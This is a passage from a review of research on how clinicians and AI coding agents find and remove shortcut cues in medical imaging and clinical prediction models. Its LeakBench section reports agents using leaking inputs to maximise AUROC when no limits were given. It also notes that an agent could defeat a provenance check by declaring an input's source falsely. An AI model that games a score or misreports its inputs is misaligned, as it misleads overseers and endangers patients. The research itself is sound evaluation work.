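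Even these six studies tested only whether clinicians rejected individual errors. The review sorted its evidence by whether clinicians understood the explanations, trusted the model, made better decisions, found the explanations useful, preferred one type to another and avoided unsafe reliance on AI. None of these measures whether clinicians could identify the cue that caused a model's mistakes.

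## Which interface designs help non-specialists find model failures?

Interfaces that sort a model's mistakes into groups have helped people find real faults, and interfaces that show the training data alongside the model have helped health workers improve it. However, none of the user studies described here asked doctors to look for a shortcut in a model they had built, and most participants were students or online workers. Many of these designs also help only people who already suspect a problem, although a platform could run some checks automatically on every dataset.

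### What people do with a good score

A no-code platform typically shows users an overall score and some of the misclassified images. If it has only images and diagnoses, it can't show results by patient, scanner or hospital. Even the misclassified images may be hard to use. Jungo and Hewer, for example, had difficulty tracing theirs.

In *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) studied people without a degree in machine learning, statistics or mathematics who were building models for their own purposes. They interviewed 14 of these non-experts, including a botanist and a clinical researcher, surveyed another 98, and interviewed 10 professional consultants. Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. Some put a model into use once its accuracy looked good, unaware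 that it was probably biased or overfitted.

None of the 14 interviewees doubted that their models were valid. When a model did badly, most non-experts only knew to add more data, and none had ever removed a feature to see what happened. More data from the same hospital would leave a hospital shortcut in place. The consultants were warier, building checks into each stage of the work and watching a model for weeks after putting it into use.

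Most of the non-experts knew their subject well, including how the data was collected and what might be wrong with it. Such knowledge can expose a spurious cue, but high accuracy gave them no reason to apply it. For some purposes this did no harm. For example, one participant's detector of household sounds worked well only in his own home, but he didn't need it to work elsewhere.

Doctors using today's platforms may behave differently from the non-experts in the study, most of whom were trained software engineers. Only one of the 98 people surveyed could not program. Doctors may know less about testing software but more about how a wrong answer can harm a patient.

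### Sorting mistakes into groups

Slice discovery programs look for groups of similar images on which a model often fails. Users can run one without suspecting a cue beforehand, but they have to work out what the images in a group have in common. Oakden-Rayner's team used a similar program on pneumothorax images and found groups that differed in how many patients had drains.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people interpret such groups correctly. The 15 participants were computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. The model detected objects such as giraffes and broccoli, and the researchers had not planted any faults in it. Each participant saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and, for each group, described a kind of picture on which the model did badly. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced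 some of the groups, and the rest were random selections of the model's mistakes.

The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description and ran the model on them. They counted a description as correct if

accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those matching the description > 20 percentage points.

By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching photographs.

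Participants who used Domino therefore found real faults, but about a quarter of their descriptions were wrong, and they had no easy way to tell which. The number of photographs a description fitted was little help, because descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 in a group were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs' groups.

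This can happen because the programs are designed to select mistakes. Suppose a model detects 70% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. In 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it would miss 60. If a program put 20 of those 60 in one group, the user might blame the fences, because they would not see the 140 fenced giraffes that the model detected. A radiologist could make the same mistake with a group of missed pneumothoraces that all came from portable X-ray machines. To check, the radiologist would need to run a subgroup test on all the portable images, including those the model got right.

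Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the programs' groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from discussing the competing descriptions. Some participants wanted to see more photographs to check their ideas, but the interface did not allow this.

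### Letting software describe the group

Hospital records already contain words for many patient groups, so software can describe the groups automatically. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) presents AFISP, a program that does this. The user chooses features that might matter, such as age, illnesses and type of hospital. The program uses these features to find the part of the test data on which the model is expected to do worst, then looks for short rules that describe the patients in that part.

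The researchers applied AFISP to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 91 features and records of 60,998 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall, but AFISP found 13 groups for which performance was significantly below the minimum the researchers had set. The worst score, 0.81, was for patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by at least two features, so someone who checked one feature at a time would not have found them.

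A doctor can understand a group description like "anaemia and lung disease" without knowing how the program works. But the demonstration measured which groups the program finds, not what doctors conclude from them. Doctors might suspect a shortcut when the real problem is that the patients are harder to assess or too rare in the training data. When Subbaswamy and colleagues added more training examples from one of the groups the model did worst on, it improved on that group, so a shortage of examples was probably part of the problem. The program also can't find a group defined by a feature the user left out, so the user would have to include the scanner or chest drain to detect reliance on it.

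Some software also proposes the cues. *SpurLens* (2025) describes a tool that finds spurious cues in models that process both images and text. People who checked the tool's labels for cues in everyday photographs agreed with them about 92% of the time on one collection and 89% on another. This shows that the labels were fairly reliable, but the check didn't test whether people can use the tool to find a fault.

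### Explaining a surprising word

A text classifier can treat a word as evidence for the opposite label from the one people would expect. For example, "problems" predicts a positive product review because satisfied customers write "no more problems". *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) tested ways of explaining such words to 300 online workers.

Each participant judged four surprising words, using one of six interfaces. One interface offered no help. The others offered a pie chart of the positive and negative reviews containing the word, a list of example reviews, a list of common phrases, or the chart combined with either list. Participants decided whether each word suggested a positive or negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence.

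Without help, participants did no better than guessing, getting the direction right half the time and both answers right a quarter of the time. The chart combined with examples or phrases worked best. People who saw only the chart also gave more correct answers than those without help, but did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. None of the interfaces made people significantly more confident. Users' impressions of an interface are therefore a poor measure of how much it helps them.

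The study can't show whether these tools help people reject a spurious cue, because every word it tested was a valid cue that the AI should use. An interface that persuaded people to accept anything would have scored well. A similar chart for Zech's X-rays would correctly show that pneumonia was much more common among images with Mount Sinai's metal tokens, which could persuade a doctor that the tokens are good evidence.

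People also invent explanations for meaningless cues. Qu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as if they were predictive, and participants made up reasons for them. A doctor who saw a highlighted scanner setting might think of a medical reason for it. A better test of these interfaces would mix valid cues with spurious ones and count how often people tell them apart.

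### Marking a cue as spurious

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) describes a way for people to remove spurious cues they have identified. The models first score an image for a set of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predict the label from those scores. The user marks the spurious concepts, and the software removes them and retrains the model.

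Six computer science graduate students tried this on models that separate waterbirds from landbirds and cats from dogs. In some models the concepts were words, and in others they were small patches of training images. When two people reviewed the same bird model, they agreed on 98% of the image patches but only 51% of the words. For the cat and dog models, they agreed on 82% of the patches and 45% of the words. Words can be ambiguous: "greenness" could describe feathers or leaves.

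The table shows accuracy on the group of images where each model did worst, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

| Version of the model | Birds, words | Birds, patches | Cats and dogs, words | Cats and dogs, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% | 84.5% | 52.4% |
| Marked concepts removed | 13.9% | 74.4% | 73.9% | 55.0% |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 53.3% |
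| Removed, then retraining with CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% | 89.3% | 57.3% |

Removing the concepts made both word-based models worse, probably because they had too few useful concepts left. Ordinary retraining often brought the shortcut back in another form. For example, after users removed "beach" and "lake" from the bird model, it started relying on "water".

CBDebug, the researchers' own method, gives more weight to images in which the spurious cue points to the wrong answer. In simplified form, the weight of an image is

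share of such images if labels and cues were unrelated / actual share of such images.

Suppose half the birds are waterbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds but only 5% of the landbirds appear over water. Waterbirds over land then make up 2.5% of the images. They would make up 25% if label and background were unrelated, so each of these images gets a weight of 10. An image of a waterbird over water gets a weight of about 0.5. With these weights, the model can no longer do well by relying on the background. CBDebug also blends pictures of the marked concepts into some training images.

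The results for the bird model with words varied widely between sessions, but the method clearly helped on average. The study is weaker evidence that people can find shortcuts, because the researchers had told participants about the wolf classifier that relied on snow and said they had added possibly spurious entries to the list of words. Participants only had to recognise a bad cue in a list, which is much easier than thinking of one. A radiologist could not mark "image sharpness" as spurious if it was not on the list.

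Another way to correct a model is to generate counterexamples to its shortcut. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), this requires knowledge of the subject but no expertise in data science.

### A hundred healthcare experts and a diabetes model

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction tool in two studies, one with 70 healthcare experts and one with 30, using a model that predicts diabetes from patient records. Participants could exclude a measurement or a range of patients, such as those over 80, and retrain the model. They could also have the software flag possible problems in the data, such as extreme values or too few patients of one kind, and choose which to correct.

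The researchers compared three dashboards. One described the training data, another showed which measurements and rules the model relied on, and the third combined the two. People with the combined dashboard improved the model significantly more than the other groups did, although they found the work more demanding. Information about the model was not enough on its own to guide changes to the data. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (2023), a technical report on the same project, also recommends combining the two kinds of explanation.

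This is the best evidence in this section that an interface can help medical experts improve a model without writing code. But improving a model's performance can conflict with removing a shortcut, which often lowers the score on ordinary test data because the cue is predictive there too. The dashboards showed the model's accuracy and its change since the previous version. In the earlier example of a model that relies on both real skill and a hospital tag, removing the tag's influence could lower the displayed AUROC from 0.83 to 0.70, and a doctor might well undo the change.

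### Does the order of mistakes matter?

People who correct a model usually see its answers one after another, so early mistakes could affect how they judge later ones. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 713 online workers. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked where a model had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real model, so the researchers could control when the mistakes appeared.

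In the first experiment, the model's boxes were right 60% of the time overall. Halfway through, their accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group and fell from 80% to 40% for another, while for a third it stayed at 60%. The participants' own boxes covered about 76% of the face on average, with almost no difference between the groups. Early mistakes by the model made participants slightly less likely to accept wrong boxes on difficult images. In the second experiment, the model's accuracy changed between two sessions instead of within one, and this had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with the model.

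The accuracy of the model's box mattered more than the order. In the first experiment, people covered 80% of the face when the box was right and 69% when it was wrong. Wrong boxes may have misled them, but some of the difference comes from the task itself, since anyone who confirmed a correct box got a perfect score.

These results suggest that a clinic does not need to worry much about the order in which doctors review images. But anyone can see that a box has missed a face, at least if the picture isn't too blurred, and the experiments do not show how early mistakes affect a doctor looking for a pattern across many X-rays.

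### Experiments inside a language model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without technical training experiment on a language model's internal calculations. For each word or part of a word in a prompt, the tool shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer. The user can drag a state from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. In one example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Dragging in a state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris", so that state must carry information that can affect the answer.

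The researchers randomly assigned 61 people without a formal background in AI to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an existing teaching tool. On a 13-point test of how language models work, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 points worse to 0.34 points better for PatchLens, so the result is inconclusive but rules out a large advantage for PatchLens.

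PatchLens encouraged people to experiment. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 people who used the other tool. PatchLens users also found the work less mentally demanding. Their average test score was lower, but they rated their own understanding about as highly as the other group did (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30). Within each group, though, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the test.

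The study was about learning and didn't ask participants to find a fault. An earlier workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students suggests why finding one might be difficult. Most of those who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but they struggled to tell whether it was part of a general pattern. A shortcut is a general pattern, so a doctor checking a model that reads radiology reports would have to repeat the experiment on many reports. It would be simpler to delete a suspicious sentence from each report and see whether the model's diagnosis changes, which doesn't require access to its internals.

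### Who has tested these designs?

| Study | Participants | What they compared | Did people find a real fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 15 computer science students | Two grouping programs and random mistakes | Often, but many descriptions were wrong |
| Qu and colleagues | 300 online workers | Five kinds of help and no help | There was none to find |
| Enouen and Galhotra | Six computer science graduate students | Ways of correcting the model | They recognised spurious cues in a list, after a warning |
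| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 70 and 30 healthcare experts | Three dashboards | They improved the model, but the study was not about shortcuts |
| Pesenti and colleagues | 713 online workers | Different orders of mistakes | They corrected visible mistakes by an invented model |
| Lincroft and colleagues | 61 people without AI training | PatchLens and another teaching tool | They did not look for one |

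The students' results may not apply to doctors. A radiologist might recognise a group of missed pneumothoraces faster than a student would, but might also be quicker to think of a wrong medical explanation. The trials of saliency maps had more medical participants, but mostly measured diagnoses rather than whether people found faults.

### Checks that do not wait for a suspicion

Yang's non-experts would have had little reason to open any of these tools, because they already trusted their models. A platform could instead run some checks when the user uploads data, and warn the user or refuse to continue if one fails.

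Splitting the data by patient is the easiest check to make compulsory. The platform would ask for a patient identifier with each image and keep all of a patient's images on the same side of the split, so the user would not need to understand leakage. If the clinic had no identifiers, the platform could still train the model but warn that its score might be too high.

Searching for duplicates, as Google's platform already does, can't replace patient identifiers, because different images of the same patient are not copies.

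A platform could also require the user to state the source of each image, such as the hospital or camera, and then check whether the source is related to the diagnosis. Suppose a clinic uploads 200 photographs of eyes with glaucoma and 200 of healthy eyes. If 150 of the glaucoma photographs and 60 of the healthy ones come from camera A, the camera alone would predict the diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.725. The platform could simply tell the user that 75% of the glaucoma photographs and 30% of the healthy ones came from camera A. An eye doctor who had never heard of shortcuts might see the problem from those percentages.

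A checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends looking for such links between records and labels, and collecting data in which possible confounders vary within every diagnosis. Software can compare records with labels automatically, but by the time someone uploads the images, it may be too late to collect them differently.

Source checks should usually warn the user rather than block the model. A specialist hospital may really see sicker patients, and a doctor can judge that better than the platform. But people could learn to ignore warnings if they see too many. If a platform tested 20 unrelated fields at the usual 5% significance level, about one would trigger a warning by chance. Showing the largest differences first would help.

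Yang and colleagues proposed but did not test a design in which experts contribute their knowledge before seeing any score. The user would first choose cases the model ought to get right, and the software would warn if the selection was lopsided, for example if it included only patients with the disease. After training, the user would see the model's answer for each case. A radiologist might include several pneumothoraces without drains, and would then see whether the model missed them.

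The EXMOS feature that points out problems in the data is the closest thing to an automatic warning in the user studies above. Those problems did not include patients who appear in both the training and test sets, or a link between camera and diagnosis. Software can also look for suspicious features inside the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent looked for such features in a pneumothorax model without any labels for chest drains.

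Checks based on records work only if the records reach the platform. Medical image files often include the scanner and its settings, but exporting them as ordinary pictures usually removes this information. If the Leicester team's platforms had received only exported pictures, they could not have warned that staff used enhanced depth imaging mainly for suspected drusen. That warning would have required the team to enter the setting for each picture or the platform to read the original files.

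## What changes when AI agents build the model or search for the shortcut?

Coding agents can do the programming that has kept most doctors from testing and repairing their own models, but someone still has to tell them which information a model may use. When a clinician named a likely shortcut, an agent measured how much the model depended on it and greatly reduced that dependence. Agents often chose inputs that improved the model's score but made it useless in practice when nobody had specified which inputs were off limits. Researchers have also built software that searches for shortcuts nobody has named, though they have tested it mostly on shortcuts they already knew about.

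### From last place to competitive models

At the end of 2025, coding agents were still poor at medical imaging. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested three agents on 20 tasks from medical-imaging competitions, such as outlining strokes on brain scans and finding diseased teeth on X-rays. The agents had 24 hours for each task and no human help. The researchers compared the results with up to ten of the best human entries, so an agent that lost to all of them was at the 0th percentile. The three agents averaged between the 5th and the 12th percentile, and most of their submissions were at the 0th. On a separate set of medical tasks, the agents still did badly after the researchers gave them the winning teams' descriptions of their methods.

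Seven months later, *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AMID on the same 20 tasks. In AMID, several agents explore different methods in parallel, and a separate reviewer checks their work before the system accepts it. AMID beat the earlier agents on 19 tasks and tied on one. It reached or exceeded the human reference score on four, but that comparison is approximate because the original test sets are secret and the agents' test images came from the public training data.

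AMID used GPT-5.5, a newer language model than the GPT-5 used by the earlier agents. Liu and colleagues reran the earlier agents with GPT-5.5 on three tasks to separate the effect of the newer model from the effect of AMID itself.

| Task and measure | Best earlier agent, GPT-5 | Best earlier agent, GPT-5.5 | AMID, GPT-5.5 | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased teeth (average precision) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
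| Tissue outlines (overlap) | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Brain artery connections (accuracy) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The newer language model produced most of the progress on tissue outlines. It made no difference on the dental X-rays, where AMID did well by combining an ordinary detector with rules about the order of teeth in the jaw. Other tasks remained hard, such as improving ultrasound images, where AMID scored 0.19 against a human reference of 0.91.

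In Moris and Orlando's *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026), a researcher supervised a coding agent, reviewing its work at each stage and launching its experiments, but did not have to edit the modelling code. The models came 6th of 15 teams in both parts of a tissue competition and 31st of 125 in a skin-lesion competition, counting only entries that used no outside data. Each took two to seven days.

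The agent looked for patient or slide identifiers to group the images by before splitting them. It found none for those two competitions, so it split the images individually. Its score for detecting cell nuclei fell from 0.717 in validation to 0.624 on the competition's hidden test set. On a third dataset, where it could group images by slide, the score fell only from 0.855 to 0.847. Having images of the same patient on both sides of the split may explain some of the larger drop, but the hidden test images may also have been harder.

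Better competition scores do not mean fewer shortcuts. AMID matched the human reference on four tasks, one of which was rating the quality of CT scans. Kenia and colleagues had suspected that an agent could do well on this task using overall image statistics, without judging whether a scan was good enough for a diagnosis. AMID's reviewer checks how the agents split the data, calculated the score and produced the output files. Those checks would not reveal whether one of AMID's tissue models relies on the hospital signal in UNI, the pretrained pathology model it uses.

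### One clinician, one cue and a coding agent

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* describes the clearest case so far of a clinician and an agent reducing a shortcut together. A team led from University Hospital Aachen set up Claude Opus 4.6 as a coding agent that clinicians could instruct in ordinary language. The agent discusses the request with the clinician, then turns it into a specification with one main performance measure. It builds a first model and tries about 30 changes, training for up to 30 minutes each time. It keeps a change only if it improves the main measure on the validation set, and it does not see the test set until it has finished.

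This procedure can strengthen a shortcut. If the main measure is the ordinary AUROC and the validation X-rays contain the usual chest drains, the agent will keep changes that help the model use the drains. To prevent this, someone has to give the agent a goal other than getting the highest score.

In this case, a clinician asked the agent for a model that depended less on chest drains. The NIH X-rays used for training had no drain labels, so the agent suggested training a separate drain detector on a small public dataset. After the clinician approved, the agent used the detector to label the NIH images, then combined several techniques to reduce the model's reliance on drains.

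First, it balanced the training data. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain status contained between 40 and 760 patients each. One way to balance them is to give each patient a weight of

250 / number of patients in the same group.

Each group then counts as 250 patients. Half of the patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, as do half of those without, so the drain no longer helps predict the diagnosis.

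Second, the agent used gradient reversal. This adds a small component to the network that tries to detect the drain from the same internal features that the diagnosis uses. Training adjusts those features to minimise

diagnosis error − λ × drain-detection error

where λ controls how strongly the second term counts. Because of the minus sign, the features change in ways that make the drain harder to detect. Meanwhile, the added component keeps learning to detect it, so the features can't simply hide the drain from an outdated detector.

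The agent also trained the network on blends of two images and their labels (mixup) and replaced the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme numbers (label smoothing). Both are general methods for reducing a network's overconfidence and are not specific to drains.

| Measure | Without the clinician's request | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation between pneumothorax predictions and drains | 0.53 | 0.07 |
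| Share of false alarms linked to drains | 40% | 19% |
| Share of missed cases linked to the absence of a drain | 84% | 32% |
| Drain-free AUROC, SIIM-ACR collection | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| Drain-free AUROC, VinDr-CXR collection | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Drain-free AUROC, Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

The partial correlation presumably measures how closely the predictions follow the drains after allowing for the true diagnosis. If drains had no effect on the predictions, about 16% of false alarms would be on images with a drain, close to the 19% that remained. The AUROC on drain-free images rose in every test cohort. The improvement in Nagoya is particularly useful evidence because those 1,196 X-rays came from a hospital's private collection and were not used in training.

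The same drain detector supplied the labels for training and for measuring the result, and nobody checked those labels by hand. On the detector's own test images, its only errors were false alarms, so the drain-free groups should contain few X-rays with drains. The detector may have been less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. The results also don't show how much each technique contributed.

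The agent's user manual reports a sensitivity of about 68% on images without a drain and 55% in patients with one, so the model now does worse on treated patients. The training may have overcorrected, or a pneumothorax may be smaller and harder to see once a drain has removed some of the air. Doing worse on treated patients is less dangerous than doing worse on untreated ones, and the manual warns that the model is not validated for patients with drains.

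But the model still misses nearly a third of the pneumothorax cases without a drain. Its default threshold is set to limit false alarms, although according to the manual, missing a pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm. A doctor with no machine-learning training could object to that choice.

The biggest limitation is that the clinician did not discover anything new. Chest drains were already the best-known shortcut in this task, so the study shows what an agent can do after someone names a cue. Separately, six clinicians tried the system and answered a ten-item questionnaire. All six agreed that the agent understood their goals, and three said the models would need extensive external testing before clinical use. The team did not ask them to find a fault in a model, and it acknowledges that even experienced clinicians can struggle to detect shortcuts.

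The agent did question some requests. When one clinician asked for a model to outline the heart's chambers on chest X-rays, the agent explained that the chambers' boundaries are hard to see and recommended judging the model mainly by its outline of the whole heart. An agent might question a dataset in the same way, but the study did not test whether this agent would have mentioned the drains without the clinician's warning.

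### When nobody says what the model may know

A doctor may not think to forbid an agent from using information that no doctor would have at the time of the prediction. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents build models that predict which patients will die in hospital. The records included the length of the stay, procedures, and complications that developed after admission. A model predicting at admission cannot have this information, so using it is leakage.

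In the main experiment, the agents examined simulated hospital records and chose the model's inputs. The researchers told them to maximise the AUROC and, in some runs, also to predict at admission using nothing recorded later. The table shows how many runs used leaking inputs.

| Agent's language model | Date | Maximise AUROC | Also predict at admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
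| GPT-4o | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6-astra | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The instruction worked every time with the newer DeepSeek and GPT models, though with 0 failures in 10, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%. The older models often didn't follow it. The researchers also changed other parts of the setup between August and September and have no full logs of the August runs, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

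Claude ran only three times, in a different environment. It confirmed that the leaking inputs raised the AUROC, then left them out because nobody would know them at admission. An agent can therefore infer the rule by itself, but three runs are too few to show that it does so reliably.

This kind of leakage can happen without a language model. A simple program that repeatedly added whichever input most improved the AUROC chose all three leaking inputs in all ten of its runs. The problem is asking only for a high score. A doctor who asks an agent to predict which patients will die, but doesn't say when, makes the same incomplete request.

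Leakage is hard to notice from the AUROC alone. On 430,731 real admissions from an American hospital database, leakage raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by 0.38. The AUPRC depends on the share of high-scoring patients who die, and that share can change greatly when deaths are rare.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model ranks 100 of them just below 196 survivors. A leaking input moves those 100 up, so that only 20 survivors rank above them, and leaves the other 100 deaths where they were. The AUROC rises by

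(100 × 176) / (200 × 9,800) ≈ 0.009.

But if a doctor sets the cutoff just below those 100 patients, the share of patients above it who die rises from 34% to 83%. The AUROC barely changes because it compares each patient who died with all 9,800 survivors, most of whom already ranked far down the list.

The AUPRC makes the jump easier to see but does not prevent it. The simple program chose the same leaking inputs when it maximised the AUPRC, so somebody still has to be suspicious of the large improvement.

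A provenance check is more reliable because it looks up when each input became available. An input gets a 1 if hospital staff would know it by the time of the prediction, and a 0 otherwise. For an input calculated from several others, the rule is

availability = lowest availability among its sources.

A "risk score" calculated from age and length of stay therefore gets a 0. A calculated input without declared sources also fails, so an agent can't avoid the check by leaving them out. When the researchers gave the leaking inputs harmless names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, a filter that looked for forbidden names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none, while the provenance check caught it every time. Removing the flagged inputs and retraining repaired the model.

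The check still relies on what the agent declares, so a false statement about an input's source can defeat it. It also depends on someone correctly deciding when each item became available. Clinicians have not yet independently checked Bao and colleagues' decisions.

A domain expert is well suited to decide which inputs would be available at the time of prediction. A doctor knows that a diagnosis in the discharge record may describe a complication that arose days after admission. The doctor may not need to check every input. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told an agent that its inputs had to be available at the time of prediction, without naming the ones that broke the rule. The agent removed all three leaking inputs in all three runs, although in two of them it also seems to have removed some useful inputs. Telling it only that it had failed the check did not work.

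One sentence about the time of prediction can therefore prevent serious leakage, at least with some current agents. Neither that sentence nor a provenance check would stop the drain shortcut, because a drain is visible on the X-ray when the model makes its prediction.

### Searching for cues in text

To find cues that nobody has named, software must propose candidates and then test whether the model uses them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never". It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text, so software can search the whole dataset for the pattern and measure how well it predicts each label. UNMASK keeps only patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in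 another, which removes many chance findings.

To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, a language model rewrites texts to remove it while preserving their meaning, and a second language model checks the result. The effect on each text is

Δp = probability after the edit − probability before the edit

where the probability is the one the classifier gives to the label associated with the pattern. UNMASK counts the pattern as a cue that the classifier uses if the average falls by more than a set margin and the drop is statistically significant.

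Ravuru and Srivastava tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. UNMASK proposed ten patterns, including the known cues of shared words and negation, and confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One rejected pattern paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It was strongly associated with a label in the data, but neither model depended on it, so someone who checked only the correlation would have wrongly flagged it as a shortcut.

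On film reviews, the method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. The researchers had expected this because the patterns were words that express an opinion, which the classifier is supposed to detect.

In a test on classifiers that detect toxic comments, UNMASK found patterns for six of the eight identity groups that people had labelled in the data, but missed "male" and "female". Retraining the last layer of BERT with UNMASK's patterns raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand.

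A hospital could try this on a model that reads radiology reports. A short program can easily check whether a report ends with one clinic's standard sentence, but not whether it has a certain writing style. The edits can also change the correct label, as six of 100 accepted edits did in one check.

### Searching for cues in images

Image cues are harder to list because the features inside a network have no names. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, had an AI agent name these features. They built a training set of 1,152 chest X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did.

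The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to translate the fixed features of the chest X-ray model RAD-DINO into 12,288 new ones, of which only 64 are active at once. Sparse features like these are often easier to interpret individually. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with a pneumothorax from those without, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe what each one highlighted and score how spurious it was from 0 to 10.

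The agent had no drain labels. In one version, the researchers asked it to look for tubes and similar equipment. In another, they asked only for cues that were not themselves evidence of a pneumothorax. In the second version, 38 features scored at least 8, including drains, ECG leads, printed text and image borders.

The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the features the agent had picked. Before retraining, its accuracy was 33.3% in the worst of the four groups formed by pneumothorax and drain status. Several retrained versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% worst-group accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data.

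An accuracy of 56% is still poor for a yes-or-no question. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The researchers also chose their training settings using 100 other patients grouped by drain status. A clinic with an unknown shortcut would have no such labels and might choose worse settings. The improvement suggests the agent found the drains, but it does not show whether the original classifier also used the leads, text or borders.

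Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for signs of a shortcut in a model's mistakes instead. They use the standard task of sorting waterbirds from landbirds. Software divides the network's internal representation into about ten visual concepts for each class, such as feathers or open water. For each misclassified photograph, it calculates a change to the representation that would push the model towards the right answer, then checks which concepts appear or disappear.

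When the model misses a waterbird on land, the bird's shape is already in the picture, so the correction tends to add water. When the model mistakes a landbird over water for a waterbird, the correction tends to remove the water. The score for a concept is

½ × (net share of misses where the correction adds it + net share of false alarms where the correction removes it).

If the correction added water in 70% of the misses and removed it in 60% of the false alarms, with no changes in the other direction, water would score 0.65. The researchers treat scores above 0.55 as suspicious. On the bird photographs, concepts above this threshold mostly showed background. But on photographs of faces, where the model had to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious cue, the flagged concepts were only weakly related to gender.

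Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts without retraining improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 17.9 percentage points for the birds and 10.4 for the faces, which supports the idea that the model was using those concepts. However, the researchers chose the 0.55 threshold on datasets whose spurious cues they already knew, and they did not report a test on medical data.

The method also needs the model to make mistakes that reveal the shortcut. In the X-ray collection that Fel and colleagues built, a model that relied only on the drain would have made no such mistakes on similar X-rays. Their agent could still identify the drain as suspicious because it judged what each feature showed and did not rely on the model's mistakes.

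### Judging a list of cues

With these tools, an expert could start from a list of possible cues instead of imagining them. The lists are short enough to review. At 30 seconds per feature, a radiologist could go through 120 in an hour. In Enouen and Galhotra's study, the students who marked spurious concepts agreed much more often about pictures than about words, so image features might be easier to judge if the list showed example pictures.

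But none of the three studies asked domain experts to judge its list. In the chest X-ray study, the agent also judged the list. It probably does this best for cues that are already in the medical literature, such as drains. The photographs alone would not show that staff in Leicester switched on enhanced depth imaging when they suspected drusen. Someone who worked there could recognise that setting immediately if the list mentioned it, but the software would first have to find a trace of it and describe it correctly.

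A list can also mislead, because the agent may describe a feature wrongly and some cues will be missing, as "male" and "female" were from the list for toxic comments. Experts should add cues from their own knowledge of the clinic before they read the software's suggestions, which might otherwise narrow their search.

An expert could then hand the suspicious entries back to a coding agent, which would build a detector for each cue, run a subgroup test and retrain the model if necessary. The Aachen work shows that an agent can do most of this for drains. Nobody has yet tested whether such a list helps clinicians find a shortcut in a model when they don't already know about it.
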